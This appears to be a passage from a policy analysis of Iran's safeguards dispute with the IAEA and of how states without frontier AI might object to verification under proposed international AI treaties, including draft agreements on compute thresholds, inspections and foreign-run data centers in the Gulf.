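Grossi answered this charge at a press conference during the November 2026 Board meeting. According to Europa Press' *Teherán rechaza los argumentos del director del OIEA* (2026), he said there was no double standard because Israel was not a party to the NPT. He said there would be one if Israel were a party and he treated it differently from Iran, and added that he would like Israel and every other country to join.

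Baghaei replied on 18 November that Grossi had confused formal legal status with institutional responsibility and impartiality. He argued that if Iran is held to account because it belongs to the NPT, Israel's absence from the treaty should not shield it forever from demands to join. He cited the 1995 resolution on the Middle East, which called on all states in the region to join the NPT and put their facilities under full safeguards. He also cited the 2000 review conference, which repeated the call and named Israel.

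Grossi was right to defend the IAEA's conduct, because the agency cannot inspect a country without an agreement that allows it. Iran relies on the same principle when it says that it never ratified its Additional Protocol. But Baghaei was criticizing unequal coverage, and he is right that Grossi's answer does not make coverage fairer, because Iran's complaint is precisely that Israel lawfully stayed out.

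The 1995 resolution adds political weight to the complaint but little legal force. The NPT's parties adopted it at the conference that extended the treaty indefinitely, and many Arab governments regard it as one of the concessions that secured the extension. It cannot bind Israel, which was not a party to the treaty, and it gives the IAEA no new powers. The resolution's sponsors, the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia, are the governments that owe Iran an answer.

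A 1981 Security Council resolution gives Iran a better precedent. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that was under IAEA safeguards, the Council unanimously condemned the attack and called on Israel to place its own nuclear facilities under safeguards. Israel did not comply, and the Council took no further action.

None of this releases Iran from its own safeguards agreement. Israel was already outside the NPT when that agreement entered into force in 1974, so its absence is not a change from the circumstances in which Iran accepted the agreement. Treaty law sometimes allows a state to suspend its obligations after a serious breach by another party, but Israel cannot breach a treaty it never joined. Israel's status justifies criticism and perhaps a refusal to take on new duties. Brazil defends such a refusal by citing the nuclear powers' failure to disarm.

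South Korea would be a more helpful comparison for Iran under Grossi's own test. In 2004 South Korea, an NPT member and an American ally, admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium, some of it nearly to weapons grade, and separated plutonium. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea non-compliant, which looks lenient beside Iran's treatment. But South Korea had volunteered the information and its scientists had produced less than a gram of each material, whereas the main charge against Iran is that it would not explain what inspectors had found.

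Najafi also complains of unequal burdens. In June 2026 he said that Iran accounted for more than 72 percent of the IAEA's verification work in states with a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol, but had only 3 percent of the world's nuclear facilities. The first figure is a share of the work in a few dozen countries, most of which have little nuclear material, while the second is a share of facilities in the entire world. Iran was making uranium that requires monthly checks, so it would have received far more visits than its neighbors under any rule based on risk.

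### Condemning one attack and not another

Baghaei also criticized Grossi's choice of words. He said Grossi had used the word "condemn" about violence at the Russian-held Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine. After the strikes on Iran, Grossi said in general terms that nobody should attack nuclear facilities, but did not condemn those responsible.

Some Iranian versions of this charge are overstated. Najafi told the Board in June 2026 that the IAEA had been unable to express even simple concern about the attacks. But on the first day of the strikes, Grossi reminded the Board of General Conference resolutions under which any armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility violates the UN Charter and international law. He said such facilities must never be attacked. In March 2026, he told the Board that everyone had been following the new attacks "with concern" (IAEA, 2026). The agency's reports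 also identify Israel and the United States as the attackers.

Even so, Grossi's tone differed between the two cases, and the difference is easier to explain than to defend. Russia and Ukraine blame each other for the attacks at Zaporizhzhia, so Grossi could condemn those without accusing a particular government. Condemning the strikes on Iran would have meant condemning the United States, which openly took credit for its part. In November 2026 Grossi was also a candidate for UN Secretary-General, and any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a candidate. That gives Iran a reason to suspect his motives, though Russia could veto him too.

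The best-supported part of Iran's case is the IAEA Board's inconsistent response to attacks. In its resolution of 20 November 2025, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (the same title as its June finding), the Board regretted that Iran had withheld information for five months but did not mention the attacks on Iran five months earlier. It left them out again in June 2026. Yet in March 2022 it had deplored Russia's invasion of Ukraine and seizure of nuclear facilities there. The obvious explanation is that the United States co-sponsored the resolutions on Iran. Western governments have not given a convincing answer to this argument.

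However, a biased resolution can still contain a correct finding, and Iran owes its declarations under the safeguards agreement whatever Grossi or the Board says about the bombing. The omissions justify public criticism and a demand that the Board acknowledge the attacks, and they might justify some delay to agree on stricter handling of information. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran wrote to the IAEA about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program, and asked that nobody disclose or misuse what inspectors learn. That request is reasonable given the spying in Iraq in the 1990s.

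### Is inspection impossible?

Iran's legal defense is that it cannot perform its obligations. Najafi (2026) told the IAEA Board of Governors on 9 September that the two rounds of attacks had made safe access "materially impossible" (*Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). He cited Articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties and pointed out that the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for safety.

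Article 61 applies when an object indispensable to carrying out a treaty disappears or is destroyed. If the loss is temporary, the state may only suspend the treaty. Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations that remain. A state cannot rely on either article if its own breach caused the problem. The International Court of Justice read both narrowly in 1997, when it rejected Hungary's attempt to use them to escape a treaty with Slovakia about dams on the Danube. The convention covers only treaties between states, not agreements with an organization like the IAEA, but customary law has much the same rules.

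Neither article fits Iran's situation well. Nobody has shown that the bombs destroyed the uranium that inspectors need to verify. The attacks drastically changed circumstances and made it more dangerous for Iran to report and to admit inspectors, but its duties to do so are the same.

Najafi's wording is closer to another doctrine, force majeure. It excuses a state from an obligation that events beyond its control have made materially impossible, but only while those events last and only for the obligations they actually prevent. Iran therefore has to make its case duty by duty:

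| What Iran owes the IAEA | Does it require a dangerous visit? | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| A written report on the bombed sites and their uranium | Not for what Iran already knows, though a full count might | The IAEA has received none |
| Design information for the new Isfahan enrichment plant | No, the IAEA offered to examine it in Tehran | Iran has not agreed |
| Access to undamaged sites | Only while attacks continue or seem likely | Inspectors returned to many in 2025, but only to Bushehr since February 2026 |
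| Access to bombed sites | Yes, during attacks; disputed at other times | None since June 2025 |

Iran's failure to submit the written report is its hardest omission to excuse. Its safeguards agreement requires the report "without delay", and Iran promised it again in Cairo. In late 2025 Australia's mission to the UN in Vienna called the report the essential first step. Najafi (2025), in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, answered that damaged sites were probably contaminated and that sending Iranian technicians there was neither safe nor feasible. That could excuse an incomplete report, but Iran could still write down what each site held before the attacks, what it has moved since, and what it does not know.

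Iran's argument is stronger when it comes to the bombed sites. Western governments and Grossi insist that the safeguards agreement cannot be suspended "under any circumstances", which is too absolute, since nobody expected inspectors to work during the bombing. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the four Western powers concede that safety concerns have affected inspections, but add that no current technical or nuclear safety reason keeps inspectors away. That addresses radiation and perhaps rubble, but not the risk of another air strike, which is Iran's main point. The United States and Iran were again exchanging fire in the week of the September vote, and a visit to a bombed site might well have been reckless.

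But the danger doesn't explain which sites Iran has opened to inspectors. Of its 22 declared facilities, 13 were not attacked in June 2025, and the IAEA (2025) reported that November that inspectors had returned to many of these. Since the second war began, inspectors have visited only Bushehr, which is a strange exception if danger is the reason for keeping them out of the other sites. Iran reported attacks on the Bushehr site on four dates in March and April 2026, and satellite images showed damage about 350 meters from the reactor. Iran still let inspectors in on 1 June.

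In early 2026, the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic at Isfahan near the entrance to tunnels where Iran had stored its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. People could reach the entrance, but the traffic doesn't prove that anyone moved the uranium.

Iran's own diplomacy also weakens the defense. In Cairo, it accepted procedures for the bombed sites less than three months after the first attacks. It ended that agreement because of a Board resolution (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*), not because of a new strike. Najafi claims both that treaty law allows suspension and that Iran has suspended nothing, although its president signed a law suspending cooperation.

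In September 2026 President Masoud Pezeshkian said that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. Grossi, in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi Sounds Alarm on Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), likewise said Tehran had indicated it would not cooperate before a broader political deal. A state that offers inspections in exchange for concessions implies that it can allow them, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they are impossible. On a charitable reading, Iran means that a deal would end the threats and so remove the danger.

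At most, the defense excuses delaying visits to particular bombed sites while attacks continue or seem imminent. It does not cover the missing report, the design documents or most of the undamaged facilities. Nor does it cover the uranium traces, because inspectors were asking about them six years before the war. Iran told the IAEA in November 2026 that it would resume full implementation once legal and practical conditions permitted. The agency suggested starting with "technical and gradual measures", and a written report would be one such measure that puts no inspector at risk.

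### Leaving instead of refusing

If Iran believes its NPT bargain has failed, it can lawfully leave the treaty under Article X, which allows withdrawal in response to extraordinary events. Two rounds of air strikes on its nuclear facilities give it a very strong case for invoking that clause.

Iranian politicians openly discussed leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in November 2026. *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, listed the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader, among those calling for Iran to reconsider its membership. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported a debate among members of parliament on 13 November. Ten days later, the head of a parliamentary committee said several withdrawal bills were ready and awaiting a decision by the country's leaders,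 according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026).

Withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty would put Iran in the same legal position as Israel and India and end its safeguards agreement. It would not undo earlier breaches or help anyone locate the uranium. The double-standards argument supports withdrawal better than it supports Iran's present conduct. If the rules are too unequal to deserve obedience, a state can openly reject them, as India did. Iran instead claims the rights of a member while failing to meet many of a member's obligations. Its reluctance to withdraw is understandable, since giving notice would look like preparation for a bomb and could provoke another attack.

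### What inspected states learn from the attacks

Governments with inspected nuclear programs have probably noticed that safeguards did not protect Iran from attack. In February 2026 Grossi attended talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva to advise on verification, and the second round of attacks began two days after the talks ended. Israel, which allows almost no inspections of its nuclear facilities, has nuclear weapons, as does North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the NPT. Some people in Tehran have probably concluded that nuclear weapons protect a country better than inspections do.

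States may also learn not to disclose where their facilities are. In June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about its new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the strikes began. Iran later said the site had been attacked. More than a year afterward, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any uranium. There is no public proof that the attackers used IAEA information, and they had excellent intelligence of their own. But a government that has just lost several declared sites has an obvious motive to hide the next one, even if every inspector is honest.

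Iraq is an uncomfortable precedent. After Israel bombed its inspected reactor in 1981, Iraq stayed in the NPT and kept admitting inspectors to declared sites while it built a secret nuclear weapons program, which was discovered in 1991. Historians disagree about how much the attack contributed to Iraq's decision to build the program.

Other governments could instead conclude that fuller cooperation would have been Iran's best protection, because it would have removed the attackers' stated reason for attacking. Most inspected states have never been attacked over their nuclear programs, and few of them enriched uranium close to weapons grade or left inspectors' questions unanswered for six years. This reading is plausible, but no one can test it, and Najafi maintains that 25 years of inspections had only ever been a pretext.

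Accepting safeguards does not guarantee that a state's nuclear facilities will be safe from attack. In May 2026 a drone strike damaged electrical equipment at the Barakah power plant in the United Arab Emirates, which has an Additional Protocol, and backup diesel generators had to take over. The following month, Grossi told the IAEA Board that the conflict had harmed the safeguards system (IAEA, 2026).

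The same problem would arise if a treaty required states to declare their data centers. Some data centers in the Gulf have already been attacked, so a state could refuse to supply a list without having anything to hide. A promise not to attack declared sites would help answer that objection. India and Pakistan, which are both outside the NPT and have fought each other repeatedly, have such a pact for nuclear installations and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. That pact binds each country's most likely attacker. A promise in an AI treaty would be worth much less to a state whose most likely attacker had not signed.

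## How states without frontier AI might object to verification

AI has no equivalent yet of Iran's dispute with the IAEA, but researchers have drafted treaties and governments have made many general statements about AI. There is little evidence on whether states without frontier AI would object to verification as a way to keep them behind, although it is easy to predict from the drafts that they will see it that way.

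### How compute is divided among countries

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 percent of the AI compute installed since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. All other countries share the remaining 18 percent. An even split among the other 191 UN members would give each less than 0.1 percent, and the actual split is far from even.

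The estimate for China is the least certain because it relies partly on customs records. Epoch AI separately estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute through 2025, with a very wide margin of error. An older Epoch AI count of large chip clusters, from May 2025, put the United States at about three-quarters of total performance and China at 15 percent. The two counts measure different things, so China's lower figure in the newer one doesn't show that its share has fallen.

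Germany, Japan and France were long among the leaders in scientific supercomputing, but they had only marginal shares of large AI clusters in 2025. States without frontier AI therefore include rich American allies as well as non-aligned countries, and they need not all raise the same objections.

Other states have almost no compute. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, cites Oxford researchers who found that only 32 countries host data centers suited to advanced AI. If a treaty covered only large sites, inspectors would have no sites to visit in about 160 countries.

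### A draft treaty led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most detailed draft treaty. Its fifteen articles, with commentary, are meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist today.

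The draft sorts training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they take:

- Up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations, developers need no permission.
- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, they must submit their code and data beforehand and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before training starts.
- Above 10<sup>24</sup>, the draft bans new training runs.
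- For models that already exist when the treaty takes effect, it bans further training above 10<sup>23</sup>.

The draft would also require states to move large groups of chips into declared, continuously monitored facilities within 120 days. This would apply to any group with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would need approval to move such chips, even within a country.

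An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its initial members would be the United States and China, which would each have a veto and could admit other members. A technical body under the Council would run the inspections and propose changes to the thresholds.

States that stay outside get much harsher treatment than members:

| | Parties to the agreement | Non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| Buying AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
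| Buying chipmaking equipment | Only if the whole Council agrees | Presumption of denial |
| Renting chips in a member state | Allowed, with monitoring | Allowed, with monitoring, though the drafters say members could ban it |
| Foreign intelligence gathering | Parties promise not to obstruct it | Parties may cooperate in it |
| "Protective Actions" | Possible | Possible |

Protective Actions are measures to stop a dangerous AI project, including cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. They require credible evidence and must be proportionate. Except in emergencies, they should come only after other methods have been tried. The other members promise not to retaliate. A state may leave the agreement on twelve months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its larger chip clusters, and it can still be a target of Protective Actions after it leaves.

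Diplomatic status can also keep a government out of a treaty, as with Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. The drafters suggest Taiwan could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for nuclear material under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

### A gentler proposal

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) starts from national regulation instead of a ban. Each government would oversee the frontier developers in its own territory. An International AI Agency would harmonize these national rules, monitor compliance, promote research and share benefits. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, which Belfield compares to the NPT, countries could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation.

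Under Belfield's plan, regulators would give extra scrutiny to training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a hundred times the size that Scher and colleagues would ban. The threshold would rise over time so that it still covered only a few systems, and Belfield expects governance to focus on five to ten very large companies. Most oversight would therefore be domestic, although the plan eventually includes trial inspections of data centers.

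Under the certification rule, a small country might still have to regulate frontier training, which nobody there could afford, just to import advanced chips for its hospitals. The IAEA solved a similar problem with its small quantities protocol, and an AI agency could offer a simplified certificate to states with little compute.

### The predicted objection

A government that distrusted these proposals could argue as follows:

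1. The rules freeze AI capabilities at their current levels.
2. The states that lead in AI wrote the rules.
3. Latecomers lose a route to economic development.
4. The rules therefore entrench the leaders.

The draft treaty supports some of these premises much better than others, and Belfield's proposal escapes the first almost entirely.

#### Do the rules freeze current capabilities?

Scher and colleagues propose a draft agreement that would deliberately stop states without frontier AI from developing it. They list the loss of the American lead as a drawback, since American and Chinese companies would have to stop frontier development too. But everyone would keep the models they had already trained. By Belfield's figures, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, 20 times the draft's limit for new models. The strongest models of 2026 almost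 certainly took far more. The draft gives other states no right to use these models unless the owner agrees.

Many strong models are already public, which makes the freeze less severe than it looks. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations by mid-2025, and the developers of many of them had released the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Any country could keep running those models, and could adapt them as long as the extra training stayed below 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

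How much a country loses from a freeze also depends on what would happen without a treaty. If the leaders would otherwise pull further ahead, a freeze narrows the future gap, so a country that expects to fall behind loses little. A country that expects to catch up, as India might, loses a great deal.

If a treaty froze AI development, its starting date would be its most important term, because leading states that could choose the date could also choose how large a gap to preserve. The NPT's cut-off date raised the same problem. In *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, a column in a Pakistani newspaper, Mahmood (2026) writes that American policymakers want to extend their lead over China to as much as two years before they negotiate, but gives no source for this.

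Belfield's plan has no comparable freeze. Anyone with the chips and a certified regulator could train larger models. Money would be the obstacle, since Belfield expects the largest training runs of 2030 to need hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. The plan also includes a joint project in which the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training, which other countries could easily see as a closed club.

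#### Who would control the rules?

Taken literally, the second premise is false for now, because nonprofit and university researchers wrote these proposals and no government has adopted them. But a wary government would look at who could change the rules later.

In the draft treaty, amendments take effect once the Executive Council agrees. Other members may suggest changes, which the Council need not adopt, and may attend a review conference every three years. This gives them less power than the NPT gives its parties, a majority of whom must approve any amendment. A state that joined would be consenting in advance to whatever the United States and China later agreed on, which would be hard for a government already worried about sovereignty to accept.

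The Council proposed by Scher and colleagues only slightly resembles the IAEA's Board of Governors, to which they compare it. The Board has 35 members and makes decisions that some of them oppose, as it did on Iran. Under the draft treaty, a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site needs the agreement of the whole Council, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. No other party to the treaty could do so unless it joined the Council, though each state would have a say in which inspectors came.

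The drafters defend this arrangement on the grounds that no agreement could work without the two leading powers and that fewer decision-makers can act faster. Both points are true, and the Council's members would also pay the regular budget. But these are reasons to give the two powers a veto, and they don't explain why every other state should have no vote.

#### What would latecomers lose?

Suppose a university wants to train a language model for its country's main languages. The model has 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and learns from 2 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. Multiplying these two figures by six, a common rule of thumb, gives an estimate of 8.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations for the training. Sixteen H100 chips could train the model in about two months.

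This project is far from the frontier, but it falls in the draft's middle band. The university would have to open its code and training data to foreign staff and obtain written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, either of whom could refuse. The draft forbids inspectors to carry data away and requires protection against leaks. But the technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments, and the university's strongest competitors are in those two countries.

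The draft leaves states without frontier AI other ways to benefit from the technology. It encourages AI for specific uses such as medical diagnosis and lets the technical body grant exemptions from the training limits. Member states could keep running existing models and would normally be allowed to buy chips, something some of them cannot count on today. If most of the economic benefit comes from using AI instead of training it, a latecomer might lose little.

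A country that wanted its own chip industry would lose more. It would need American and Chinese approval to import chipmaking machines, and the draft treaty restricts research on better AI chips and how to make them. Member states also could not teach any of this research that the technical body classified as banned. The NPT at least has an article on cooperation in peaceful nuclear technology. The draft treaty's preamble mentions access to the benefits of AI, but no article obliges the leading AI states to provide it.

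#### Would the rules entrench the leaders?

The conclusion is partly right. A working halt would stop American and Chinese companies from building ever stronger models, so the treaty would restrain the leaders' technology more than anyone else's. But it would entrench their authority, because the two governments would decide what everyone else may train and could change the limits without asking.

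Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence built anywhere would probably kill everyone, so people in countries without AI companies have as much to gain from a halt as Americans do. A government that accepts this might tolerate very unequal terms, but others would be giving up their independence to prevent a danger they consider speculative.

A government that shares the drafters' fears could still ask whether the terms would be acceptable if the positions were reversed. The United States would be very unlikely to let two foreign governments approve training runs at American universities. The compute limits can be defended as a response to risk, but the two Council seats that look permanent are based on power, as the drafters more or less say.

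The treatment of non-parties makes this worse, because states could no longer safely refuse to join. India stayed out of the NPT in 1968 and could still import nuclear technology for some years. A state outside the draft AI treaty would have trouble buying chips from the first day and could become a target if others believed it was building something dangerous.

Treaties do not normally bind states that have not joined them, so Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defense in the UN Charter, including action before an attack occurs. The Non-Aligned Movement has long opposed such broad readings of self-defense. Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities as one precedent, but many of the governments whose signatures their treaty would need condemned those strikes.

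### What these states have actually said

Developing countries' statements on AI are mostly about access to it and a say in its governance. The Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, issued a declaration in Havana in 2023 that rejected technological monopolies that hold back developing countries. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy is largely a development plan, with proposals on skills, data and computing infrastructure. The declaration from the global AI summit India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026 likewise emphasized wider access to AI through voluntary cooperation.

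Developing countries have pursued the same aims at the UN. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on building AI capacity, proposed by China and sponsored by many developing countries. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Brookings, an American research institution, it was the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states. UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened it by calling for a global governance system and guaranteed access for developing countries.

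These statements contain three different kinds of complaint, which need different answers:

| Complaint | How common is it? | What would answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| "We had no part in making the rules." | Very common | Votes and a role in drafting |
| "We cannot get chips, models or training." | Very common | Access and assistance |
| "We will not admit foreign inspectors to our data centers." | No clear example in these texts | Limits on inspection, or possibly nothing |

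Nobody has asked these governments to accept inspectors, so the lack of examples in the last row is only weak evidence that they would. The NPT's inspections became controversial over particular demands, such as a request to see Brazil's centrifuges, and general statements about AI contain nothing that specific.

Some evidence suggests that many developing countries would support binding limits on AI. The Non-Aligned Movement has called for a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control. That position suits states that expect to face such weapons more than to own them, and they might view frontier AI in the same way. But their support for such a treaty is weak evidence of whether they would accept inspections at home.

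The United States, the leading frontier state, has rejected international authority over AI more explicitly than any other country. In September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. A treaty that began with American inspectors in other countries' data centers would be hard to reconcile with that position, and other governments would surely point this out.

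### The figure of 118 countries

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of a UN advisory body, published in September 2024, examined seven of the main international initiatives on AI governance. It found that seven countries took part in all of them, while 118, mostly in the global South, took part in none. Writers on AI governance often cite the figure of 118.

The figure is accurate, but it covers only initiatives outside the UN. According to a footnote, the advisers left out two General Assembly resolutions on AI and a 2021 recommendation on AI ethics by UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organization. Had they included these, almost every country would have been party to at least one initiative. The sample also contained a statement by ministers of the Group of Seven (G7), a club of seven rich democracies, so no more than seven countries could have been party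 to all of the initiatives.

The count is also more than two years old and predates the Global Dialogue in Geneva. It is still good evidence that small groups of mostly rich states did much of the early work on AI governance. But governments that were never invited did not refuse to take part, so the count cannot show that 118 governments object to verification.

### Three initiatives from late 2026

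Governments and companies made several new AI safety promises in the autumn of 2026, but none of these promises gives foreign inspectors a right to enter a data center.

| Initiative | Whom it covers | Legal force | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September | Six American companies | None | The companies, their boards and outside evaluators |
| Paris Call, 9 November | The governments and companies that signed | None; it is a political declaration | National authorities and independent evaluators |
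| Guterres's call for a global framework, 23 November | All countries, if they agree | None; it is a proposal | Independent oversight, with details still open |

No foreign government is a party to the White House accord, a one-page document that calls for four layers of controls and auditing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and President Trump called it "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules.

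A state without frontier AI could cite the accord to support its objections. Under the accord, American companies largely police themselves, while the draft treaty would require continuous monitoring of any cluster worth more than half a million dollars. The comparison is a little unfair, because the draft treaty would put American companies under the same monitoring and the accord leaves room for later laws. But a government could reasonably ask the United States to accept international inspectors at home before proposing to send them abroad.

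The Paris Call, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched, has wider participation. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised common methods for evaluating models, shared reports of serious incidents, and the ability to shut models down. Developers are to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

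Under the declaration, national authorities would set or recognize the safety standards and oversee compliance, so no government gives up any authority. That probably made it easier to sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration lacks strong enforcement.

Only some published versions of the Paris call mention verification. The French text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists it among the areas that need immediate results, as does the Dutch text. The version in Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and names six countries instead of nine. Nothing in the texts explains the difference, which may reflect a late edit more than a dispute.

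Sierra Leone, a low-income African state and a member of the Non-Aligned Movement, signed a declaration that calls for urgent progress on verification. One signature is weak evidence, since signing placed no burden on it, but it does count against the idea that states with little compute reject even the word "verification".

Guterres's proposal is the only one of the three addressed to every country. He asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. His proposal answers the complaint about exclusion from rule-making better than the other two do. It leaves open whether the overseers could enter a country's territory, and the sovereignty objection would begin with such entry.

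### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

The history of the NPT suggests that states without frontier AI will resent unequal inspections, but AI inspections would not necessarily fall most heavily on those states, as NPT inspections do on states without nuclear weapons. About 82 percent of recent compute is in the United States and China, so inspectors who went where the chips are would spend most of their time in those two countries.

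A lower compute threshold would bring more organizations under verification. Scher and colleagues' 16-chip rule would reach universities, banks and weather services in countries that will never train a frontier model. They chose the low figure to make secret training difficult, and they expect clusters of under a hundred chips to be hard to find. Their draft also allows lighter physical checks at sites that matter to national security. The great powers have most of the big military and intelligence data centers, and Scher and colleagues worry that this exception might look unfair.

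Inspections would also protect states without frontier AI, though differently from NPT inspections. The NPT mainly reassures states about their neighbors, but a state with few chips has little to fear from a neighbor with equally few. Its safety depends on how a handful of developers in frontier states behave, so it has good reason to support inspecting them. Most such states never had the same reason to support inspections of the five nuclear-weapon states, because inspectors were not going to remove those states' bombs.

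AI chips have many more ordinary uses than weapons-grade uranium. The same chips can train a dangerous model, translate a court hearing or help a bank detect fraud, so cutting off a country's supply would do much wider damage. Chips also last only a few years, so a country that could not replace them would soon run short.

Suppliers have more power over chips than over nuclear goods. Belfield notes that each item that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. A ban on sales to non-parties would therefore be effective, so states that joined to keep their access to chips might not be consenting very freely.

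Private companies own most of the world's AI compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. This could make verification simpler, because the US government has authority over all five companies and could require them to cooperate. It also complicates the sovereignty objection. The objection assumes that a state is protecting something of its own, but some of these companies' chips are in countries that neither own them nor control what they are used for.

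## Host states and foreign-operated AI data centers

Brazil could bargain over how much inspectors saw of the Resende plant because Brazilians owned and ran it. A government that hosts a foreign-operated AI data center controls much less of what happens inside. It can admit inspectors, but it may be unable to read the computers' logs, and the state that supplied the chips may already be collecting reports on their use.

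### Who has authority over a data center

Up to five parties can have a say over one site:

- The host state makes the law on its territory. It can search the building, cut off the electricity and order staff to hand over records.
- The owner holds the land and buildings, and sometimes the chips.
- The operator runs the computers. It decides who may log in and keeps the records of what each customer used.
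- The licensing state approved the export of the chips and may have attached conditions to their use.
- The customers keep data there, and their own country's law may follow that data abroad.

The host state has the broadest legal authority. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that even close American allies may have the power to make a company disclose data or change how it operates. Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, American authorities can also require a US company to produce data it controls in another country. The host state and the United States can therefore both reach a customer's data in an American-run data center abroad.

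The licensing state's authority is more unusual because it extends beyond its borders. The United States claims control over advanced AI chips made with American technology wherever they are, even when one foreign company transfers them to another. Since it has no police in Malaysia or the Gulf, its power to enforce this claim comes mainly from being able to refuse future shipments.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

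The best-known case is a campus that the presidents of the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) unveiled in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a plan for 5 gigawatts of data centers on 10 square miles. G42, an Emirati AI company, would build the campus and operate it with American companies. Only large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers could use the chips, and the two governments would work together to check who the customers were.

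*U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a first phase of 1 gigawatt that G42 owns and pays for, while OpenAI, Oracle and other American firms were expected to run the models and cloud services. Under a preliminary agreement, the UAE could reportedly import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips a year, with 400,000 going to American companies working in the country and 100,000 to G42.

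Less is public about the security conditions. The UAE promised strict measures to keep the technology from reaching anyone unauthorized. Chavez expected the export licenses to forbid Chinese technology and staff, require usage logs and audits, and give American officials the right to inspect. The licenses are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the final versions include those terms.

The Commerce Department granted the first large approval in November 2025. It authorized the export of 35,000 Blackwell chips to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). That was enough to fill a 100-megawatt data center in each country, and 100 megawatts is 2 percent of the capacity planned in Abu Dhabi. By July 2026 only a first batch had reached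 G42.

On 10 July 2026, the United States announced a rule that moved the UAE into the same export category as longstanding NATO allies. The Emirati government and approved companies, including G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, can now import AI chips without a license, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). The earlier security conditions ended along with the license requirement, and Just Security found no new Emirati commitments in return. Its analysts think the change probably rewarded the UAE's support in the war with Iran, and add that business ties between President Trump's family and G42's royal owner may have helped.

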